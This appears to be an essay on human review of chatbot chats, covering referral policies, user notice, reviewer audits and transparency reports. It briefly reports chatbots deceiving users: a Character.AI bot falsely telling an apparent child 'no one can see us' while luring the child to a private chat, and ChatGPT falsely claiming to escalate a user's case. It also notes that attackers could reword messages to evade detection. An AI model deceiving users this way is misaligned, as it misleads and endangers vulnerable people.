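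Human review has a real benefit if the prospect of it leads people to give up harmful plans. Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment, so a credible chance of detection might stop some attacks. A planner who only stops asking the chatbot for help has not given up, though losing that help could make an attack harder. People may change what they reveal more readily than what they do. Almost none of the girls in Reddy's survey said they would stop having sex if their parents were told.

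A company could easily confuse these responses, as an example with invented numbers shows. In the service described earlier, software and staff together recognise 875 of the 1,200 would-be attackers. Suppose a widely reported arrest then changes how these people behave, and that detection works half as well on vague messages.

| Response to the news | Would-be attackers | Recognised by staff |
|---|---|---|
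| No change | 500 | 365 |
| Vaguer wording | 150 | 55 |
| Silence | 200 | 0 |
| Moves elsewhere | 250 | 0 |
| Gives up the plan | 100 | None left to find |

The company now recognises 420 attackers instead of 875, but only 100 have given up. The number still planning an attack undetected has risen from 325 to 680. The company might wrongly conclude from the drop in flags that the publicity had deterred more than half of the attackers, so fewer flags are not evidence that a policy works.

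Chilling makes human review less effective at finding attackers, but even in this example review finds 420 people whom the company would otherwise miss. Chilling may do more harm by keeping harmless users from getting help. On the earlier figures for mass violence, review would stop being worthwhile if, each week, holding back harmed about 1 user in 120 as much as having a stranger read a harmless chat would. Sensitive Google searches fell by more than 1 in 120, although missing a search usually harms a person much less than missing a chance to talk about suicide.

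### The missing experiment

None of this evidence shows how many chatbot users hold back because a person might read their chats, or whether those who hold back are in danger. The evidence also doesn't separate fear of a reviewer from fear of the police, a data leak or an embarrassing advert. A company that reads chats but never calls the police might discourage openness very little, or nearly as much as one that does both.

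A good experiment would randomly assign users to different privacy rules that the company actually follows. One group would use a chatbot whose conversations nobody at the company could read. Another would have human review but no referral to the police, and a third would have both review and referral. All three would get the same model and helplines. *Disclose with Care* (2026) used a similar approach on a small scale, randomly giving 188 people different privacy controls in an interview chatbot to see how the controls affected what they disclosed.

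The researchers would also need to know which participants had sensitive things they might withhold. At the start, an independent team could ask everyone about suicidal thoughts, violent anger and abuse, and keep the answers from the company. Software could then measure how many of the people with suicidal thoughts told the chatbot, and how clearly. In later surveys, the team would ask participants whether they had switched to another tool or spoken to a friend or doctor. Without those surveys, the researchers couldn't distinguish a user who went to a doctor from one who suffered alone.

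Such a study would need to be fairly large. Suppose 13 percent of participants have suicidal thoughts, as in Sona's first group, and half of them would normally tell the chatbot. The researchers would need about 3,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 40 percent in the share who tell it. That is a lot of people for a university to recruit, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would need only a tiny fraction of them.

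OpenAI could also use data it already has to check whether people say less when they expect to be read. In August 2025, it disclosed that it might tell the police about users who threaten others. Al-Sibai describes the angry reaction in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. ChatGPT's user numbers kept growing, but users may still have avoided some topics. Using only aggregate data, the company could apply the method of Penney's Wikipedia study to chats about violence, suicide and abuse, with harmless topics as a comparison. Many users probably never saw the announcement, so a small change in the totals could hide a large change among those who did.

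Would-be attackers are too rare to study with either method. If one user in a million is planning an attack, an experiment with 9,000 people would probably not include any. Researchers could instead study people who admit to violent anger, but most of those people will never attack anyone, and they may react to a reviewer differently from someone who has already bought a gun for an attack.

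## What should users and the public be told?

How freely people talk to a chatbot depends partly on what they know about who may read the conversation. A company can inform them in four ways, and each can backfire.

| Kind of notice | What it lets people do | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|
| A policy published in advance | Decide what to confide, and hold the company to its own rules | Someone planning an attack learns what to leave out |
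| A message in the chat | Explain a misunderstanding, or get help, before anyone else steps in | It shows a planner which words set off the alarm, or silences someone in distress |
| Word to the user after a review or referral | Correct a mistake, complain or appeal | If it comes too early, it warns an attacker |
| A public report | Judge whether review works, and compare companies | Well-chosen figures reassure people without informing them |

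### What six companies publish

In October 2026, Cheon and colleagues collected 27 privacy policies, terms of service, safety notices and similar documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI to compare them. For each company, three evaluators answered eight questions based on the paper's criteria for referral. All three agreed on 41 of the 48 answers, and the majority decided the rest.

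The evaluators co-wrote the paper and worked from the same guidelines, so their agreement shows that they applied the guidelines consistently, but not that the guidelines are right. They disagreed only about how serious a threat must be, how much information the company passes on, and how fully it explains the process in advance.

| Company | Stated grounds for a referral | Who decides | Who receives it |
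|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Trained staff | Police |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to a person or to property; also at its sole discretion | Not stated | Police, government and others |
| Google | Harm to rights, property or safety | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta | Seven kinds of situation, from emergencies to fraud | Not stated | Police, government and others |
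| Microsoft | Danger of death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | Not stated | Police |
| xAI | Protecting rights, property or personal safety | Not stated | Not stated |

Of the six companies, only OpenAI described the whole path from detection to referral. None said which facts decide a case, such as whether the user has a weapon or a named target.

None of the companies promised to tell users after voluntarily referring their chats to the police either, although five promise, with some exceptions, to tell users when a government demands their data. Google and Meta also promise to notify users later, once an emergency no longer justifies secrecy.

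### A narrow notice beside a broad policy

The OpenAI row in the table comes from the company's April 2026 safety notice. OpenAI's US privacy policy, updated in September, is much broader. It lets the company share personal data with governments "to protect and defend our rights or property", or if OpenAI decides that a user has broken its terms or the law.

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT how to hide income from the tax authorities. Someone who had read only the safety notice would conclude that OpenAI won't report this, because nobody is in physical danger, but the privacy policy suggests it might.

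OpenAI does not specify whether its safety notice or its privacy policy governs. If the safety notice does, OpenAI limits referrals to imminent threats to other people's safety, which none of the other five companies does. The privacy policy has no such limit. Microsoft promises in one document to report only "limited information", but that promise does not apply if its general privacy statement takes priority.

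The evaluators had this difficulty too. They first treated the broad policies as the real limits, then decided that a document specifically about referral should take priority and reconsidered the seven answers this affected. All three agreed both times on whether OpenAI had narrowed its grounds for referral, but their shared answer changed. If trained readers can reach either conclusion by changing one assumption, ordinary users have little chance of working out the rule.

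A company has legitimate reasons to keep its privacy policy broad. The policy also covers payment fraud and stolen accounts, which have nothing to do with what people confide in a chatbot. Broad wording also protects the company from accusations that it broke a promise, since US regulators can penalise companies for deceiving consumers. But the company could add a sentence saying that referrals of conversations follow the safety notice, as Cheon and colleagues suggest.

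OpenAI and Meta have explained some of their alerts in specific terms. When OpenAI launched its trusted contact feature in May, it said that trained people review every alert, that they aim to do so within an hour, and that the contact does not receive the chat. Meta has said that it will alert the parent when a teenager's intent is ambiguous. Users can disagree with that rule, but they know how Meta handles doubt. Neither company has explained as clearly how it handles doubt before calling the police.

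Worked examples would help more than another definition of "credible". Cheon and colleagues offer several, including a user who writes about harming their family and then committing suicide. If the danger to the family met the criteria for a referral, the police would receive only the part about that danger, and the suicide risk would be referred to a crisis service. A company could publish a dozen such cases, including a novel, an angry outburst and a bad joke, and explain what its reviewers would do in each.

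A company should also date every change to its rules. OpenAI first disclosed its looser referral criteria in a letter to a Canadian minister, then included them in the April safety notice, but did not add them to the privacy policy in September. Users should be able to find out from a company's published rules when it might report them.

### Anthropic, Baidu and Meta on violent content

A second comparison, *AI Accomplices?* by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno, examines what Anthropic, Meta and Baidu, the Chinese company behind the chatbot ERNIE, disclose about their approach to violent content. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published it on November 23. The related project page is titled *The Illusion of AI Responsibility and Violent Content*, which suggests that Aaronson and Moreno were critical of what they found.

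*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* discusses the paper alongside Anthropic's two referrals to American police. It criticizes Anthropic's policies for covering what the company may do, but not who does it, how quickly, at what threshold, or what happens to conversations that fall below that threshold. This largely matches what Cheon and colleagues found in Anthropic's documents.

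Aaronson and Moreno's earlier paper, *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026), gives several reasons why developers struggle to put responsible AI into practice. Most computer scientists admit they don't understand how these systems arrive at their replies. Responsibility is spread among executives and designers, and chatbots change quickly. These reasons explain well why a company can't promise that its chatbot will never give a harmful answer. They are much weaker excuses for being vague about human review, because a company knows which employees may open a chat and what it has told them to look for.

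Judging Meta by its documents also has limits, because anyone can download its Llama models and run them. Meta then never receives the conversation, and whoever runs the service should have the duty to tell users who else might read it.

### When users ask the chatbot

Many people will never open a privacy policy, but they may ask the chatbot whether anyone is reading their conversation. Its answer is poor evidence because a chatbot normally can't access the company's review system to check whether software has flagged the conversation or a reviewer will read it later.

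Some chatbots have given false assurances of privacy anyway. Brinsa describes a test in which a researcher posed as a 12-year-old. A Character.AI chatbot called Kai, which presented itself as a 21-year-old man, told the researcher that "no one can see us". Character.AI's software had filtered one of Kai's messages during a sexual exchange, so the company's systems were clearly checking the conversation. Kai then tried to move the supposed child to a private chat, and its words are now in a public bankruptcy filing.

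A chatbot can also promise a review that isn't happening. ChatGPT falsely told Allan Brooks that it was escalating his conversation to OpenAI. When Brooks asked whether this was true, it insisted that it was and added that his distress had automatically triggered a critical moderation flag (Adler, 2025, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*). Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, but ChatGPT had no way to send his complaint to anyone.

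Users may reveal something they would have kept private if they wrongly believe that nobody can see the chat. Someone who mistakenly thinks a reviewer is on the way may wait for help instead of calling for it.

A true answer can still mislead by leaving something out. If a user asks whether Claude will report them to the police, "I can't contact the police" may be accurate, but it omits that Anthropic's staff can. Claude would do better to explain that software checks conversations, that staff may read some of them and contact the authorities in serious cases, and that it can't tell whether this will happen with the current conversation. It should then link to the policy.

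Before releasing a model, companies can test how often it wrongly promises users privacy or a human review. They could ask about this in several hundred ways, including in role-play and as users who seem frightened, and publish the results. They also have a legal reason to prevent such promises. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about refunds. The ruling does not bind other courts, but a company that lets its chatbot promise secrecy is taking a similar risk.

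### Messages in the chat

A fixed message from the company is more reliable than the chatbot's own account. It is probably best shown when someone first uses the service, with occasional short reminders. If users first see it after mentioning suicide, they may regret having spoken and stop talking.

A message that appears only after a conversation is flagged could also help a person planning an attack test the detection software. They could reword a question until the message no longer appeared, and so learn how to ask it without being flagged. This reveals much more about detection than a published policy does.

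ChatGPT's new ability to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence has the same weakness. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times, which limits how often someone can experiment. Ending the chat may still be worth it, since the alternative is to keep talking to someone fixated on hurting another person.

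When the concern is self-harm, it usually makes more sense to tell the user at the time. If OpenAI's software detects a serious concern about a user who has a trusted contact, ChatGPT tells the user that the company may notify that person. The user can then call the contact first, or explain that the message was a song lyric. When the concern is a planned attack, warning the user could put the intended victim in more danger, so the company should not announce a referral in advance.

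### After someone has read the chat

Most people whose conversations a reviewer reads have done nothing wrong, and they currently have no way of finding out that their conversations were read. Telling them would let them complain if the review was unjustified. But in the earlier example with invented numbers, reviewers dismiss the cases of 97 real attackers each week, along with those of about 11,400 harmless users. If the company told everyone immediately, those 97 would learn that a person had read their plans and done nothing.

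A delay reduces this problem. Under US federal wiretap law, the judge must have notice sent to the people named in an order within 90 days after the wiretap ends, but can postpone it for a good reason. A chatbot company could similarly wait 90 days, then record in the user's account settings when the review took place and what kind of concern prompted it. Account settings are better than email because an abusive partner who reads the user's email could learn from the notice that the user had confided in someone.

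European users may already have a right to some of this information. In *Pankki S* (2023), a case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can find out when and why a company's staff consulted their personal data, but usually not which employees did. The same reasoning should apply when a reviewer opens a chat, subject to any exceptions that protect criminal investigations.

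Telling the user matters more after a referral to the police, because the police may keep a record even if they decide the user is harmless. Cheon and colleagues recommend notifying the user once the risk is over. The company could delay or omit the notice if notice would obstruct an investigation, increase the danger or break a legal duty of secrecy, but it would have to record its reasons.

It is hard for the company to know when the risk is over, because the police often don't tell it what happened. To avoid waiting indefinitely, the company could notify the user after six months unless the police explain why it should wait longer. The company should tell the user what it sent, who received it, and how to correct any errors in it. It should leave out anything that would expose a relative or a potential victim who helped the police.

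### Who checks the reviewers?

Users can't see how reviewers behave, so telling users the rules is useful only if someone checks that reviewers follow them. The first safeguard is to limit what each reviewer can open. The system should assign cases to reviewers instead of letting them search, so that nobody can look up a neighbour or a celebrity. Reviewers should need a second person's approval to see the name on an account.

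The second safeguard is a log of who opened which messages, when and why. Reviewers and their managers should not be able to edit it. The company can also create fake accounts in the names of well-known people and raise an alarm if an employee opens one without being assigned the case.

An auditor can look for unjustified openings of chats by checking a random sample of the log. If 1 percent of all openings had no valid reason, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The auditor could check most entries without reading any chats, for instance by comparing the time of each opening with the time of the flag. Some checks would require reading the chat, which exposes it to another stranger, so the auditor should do this only when the log doesn't show whether the opening was justified.

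Audits are much worse at finding attackers whom reviewers wrongly dismissed. In the invented example, a sample of 300 dismissed cases would include only two or three such attackers. If attackers were a hundred times rarer, the sample would almost certainly include none. Planting fake dangerous conversations among the real ones is a better way to measure how often reviewers miss attackers.

Appeals reveal a different kind of mistake, because the user can add facts that no reviewer had. Someone who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal. If an appeal succeeds after the company has referred the user to the police, the company should restore the account, send the police a correction, and remove the old risk scores, which might otherwise make the user's next angry message look more dangerous than it is.

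The company will usually choose and pay its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset it. Letting a regulator choose the auditor would help. The auditor should also see the detailed criteria that the company keeps secret, and report publicly whether reviewers followed them.

### The figures available now

OpenAI publishes more about demands from governments than about the conversations it chooses to read. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests and 146 requests for content in the first half of 2026. Its report for the previous six months also shows that OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests, but only 1 of 10 emergency requests. Emergency requests nearly tripled between the two periods, but the number of requests doesn't show how often OpenAI disclosed data.

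For the company's own referrals over violence, the public has only a single total, of more than 200 in the third quarter.

The largest figure is also easy to misread as a count of offenders. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 child-safety reports covering 126,226 pieces of content. OpenAI has previously explained that it may file several reports about the same user or piece of content, and that the total includes supplements to earlier reports.

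These figures don't show how many conversations OpenAI's software flagged, how many its staff read, or how often either was wrong. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can tell whether the 200 referrals came from reading 1,000 conversations or 1 million.

Some laws will produce more data. According to a California State Assembly analysis, annual reports on companion chatbots will begin in July 2027, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention must post their data online. But the reports will mostly cover how often chatbots direct users to crisis services.

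Others want broader duties. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* summarises a proposal to make chatbot companies maintain, disclose and follow a policy on escalating violence. It would not impose a general duty to monitor users. Requiring companies to follow the policy would let a regulator compare it with their records. Virginia's Division of Legislative Services, in *AI Chatbots* (2026), also recommends mandatory transparency, so that people independent of the companies can oversee them. The Division counted about 100 chatbot bills across the United States this year, of which 16 became law.

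### What should OpenAI's new report contain?

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, it will explain how OpenAI trains its systems to detect and respond to violence, describe changes to its policies, and include anonymised examples and "relevant data".

A regular schedule is an improvement on occasional announcements, and the first report could put the third-quarter referrals in context by giving the fourth-quarter total. But OpenAI has committed only to publishing "meaningful findings", and it will decide which findings qualify. It has not promised to publish the number of bans, the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically, or referrals by country.

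OpenAI's examples should include at least one false alarm and one danger it missed. A company will be tempted to choose cases in which it stopped a plot, and a few dramatic successes can make a system look much more accurate than it is. OpenAI should also change or omit unusual details, because neighbours who remember the police coming to the door can recognise a user even if the name is removed.

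The table shows what a useful report would contain, with invented figures for one company over six months.

| Figure | Invented value | What it helps people judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations flagged | 400,000 | How often the alarm goes off |
| Conversations a person read | 50,000, from 38,000 users | How many people lose privacy |
| Messages read per conversation | Median of 14 | How much of a chat reviewers open |
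| Conversations reviewers dismissed | 47,000 | How many readings led to nothing |
| Cases two reviewers read separately | 2,000, with disagreement on 240 | How much depends on the reviewer |
| Fake dangerous conversations | 500 planted: software missed 75, reviewers missed 50 more | How many real dangers the company may miss |
| Contact alerts | 600, of which families called 150 mistaken | Whether alerts frighten families needlessly |
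| Referrals | 200 | How often the company goes to the police |
| Time from flag to referral | Median of 9 hours | Whether help could arrive in time |
| Outcomes of referrals | Danger confirmed in 90, none found in 70, unknown in 40 | Whether referrals are usually right |
| Appeals against bans | 300, of which 45 succeeded | How often the company admits a mistake |

The company should separate self-harm from violence throughout its reports, because the two occur at very different rates and call for very different responses. It should keep its definitions the same across reports and explain any change in threshold. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a rise in referrals means that users have become more dangerous, the software has improved or the company has become more cautious.

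If the company left out the 40 unknown outcomes, it could claim that 90 of 160 referrals, or 56 percent, were right. With all 200 included, the true share could be anywhere from 45 to 65 percent. "Danger confirmed" also needs a definition. An arrest isn't enough, since the police can arrest someone for writing a threat they never meant to carry out.

American courts already report in similar detail on wiretaps. Their annual figures include how many conversations investigators intercepted, how many were incriminating, and how many arrests and convictions followed. Chatbot companies don't control the police records they would need to count arrests and convictions, but they could ask about the outcome of every referral and publish how often they got an answer.

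### Would published rules help attackers?

The main objection to this openness is that dangerous people will read the rules too. If a company announces that it looks for a target, a weapon and a date, some people planning attacks will probably avoid mentioning one of them.

In an earlier invented example, a company investigated 1,000 worrying users and referred only those who had stated all three details. It referred 4 of the 10 attackers and 20 harmless people. Suppose that after the company publishes this rule, one of those four attackers hides the date, and half of the 20 harmless people make clear they are joking or writing fiction. The company would then refer 3 attackers and 10 harmless people. A larger share of its referrals would be correct, but it would miss one more attacker, and one attack could easily do more harm than the ten mistaken police visits avoided.

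A company can reduce this risk by explaining that these details count as evidence, but that leaving one out doesn't rule out a referral. OpenAI already warns that it may make a referral even if a user doesn't mention a target, means or timing. An attacker who hides these details also gets less useful help, because the chatbot can't tailor its advice to a building the attacker hasn't identified.

A company can also publish which facts decide a referral without publishing how its software finds them. Cheon and colleagues want companies to disclose those facts but not the detection algorithm. The US tax authority similarly publishes the tax rules but keeps secret the formula that helps it choose which returns to audit. A chatbot company could show its word lists, risk scores and methods of linking accounts only to the auditor.

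The objection is stronger against some of the figures in the table. If a company revealed that its software missed 40 percent of threats written in one language but only 5 percent in another, it would be telling attackers which language to use. It should give the auditor the rate for each language and publish only a combined one. It should also group together countries with very few referrals, because a report of one referral in Iceland could identify the user to anyone who had heard about the police visit.
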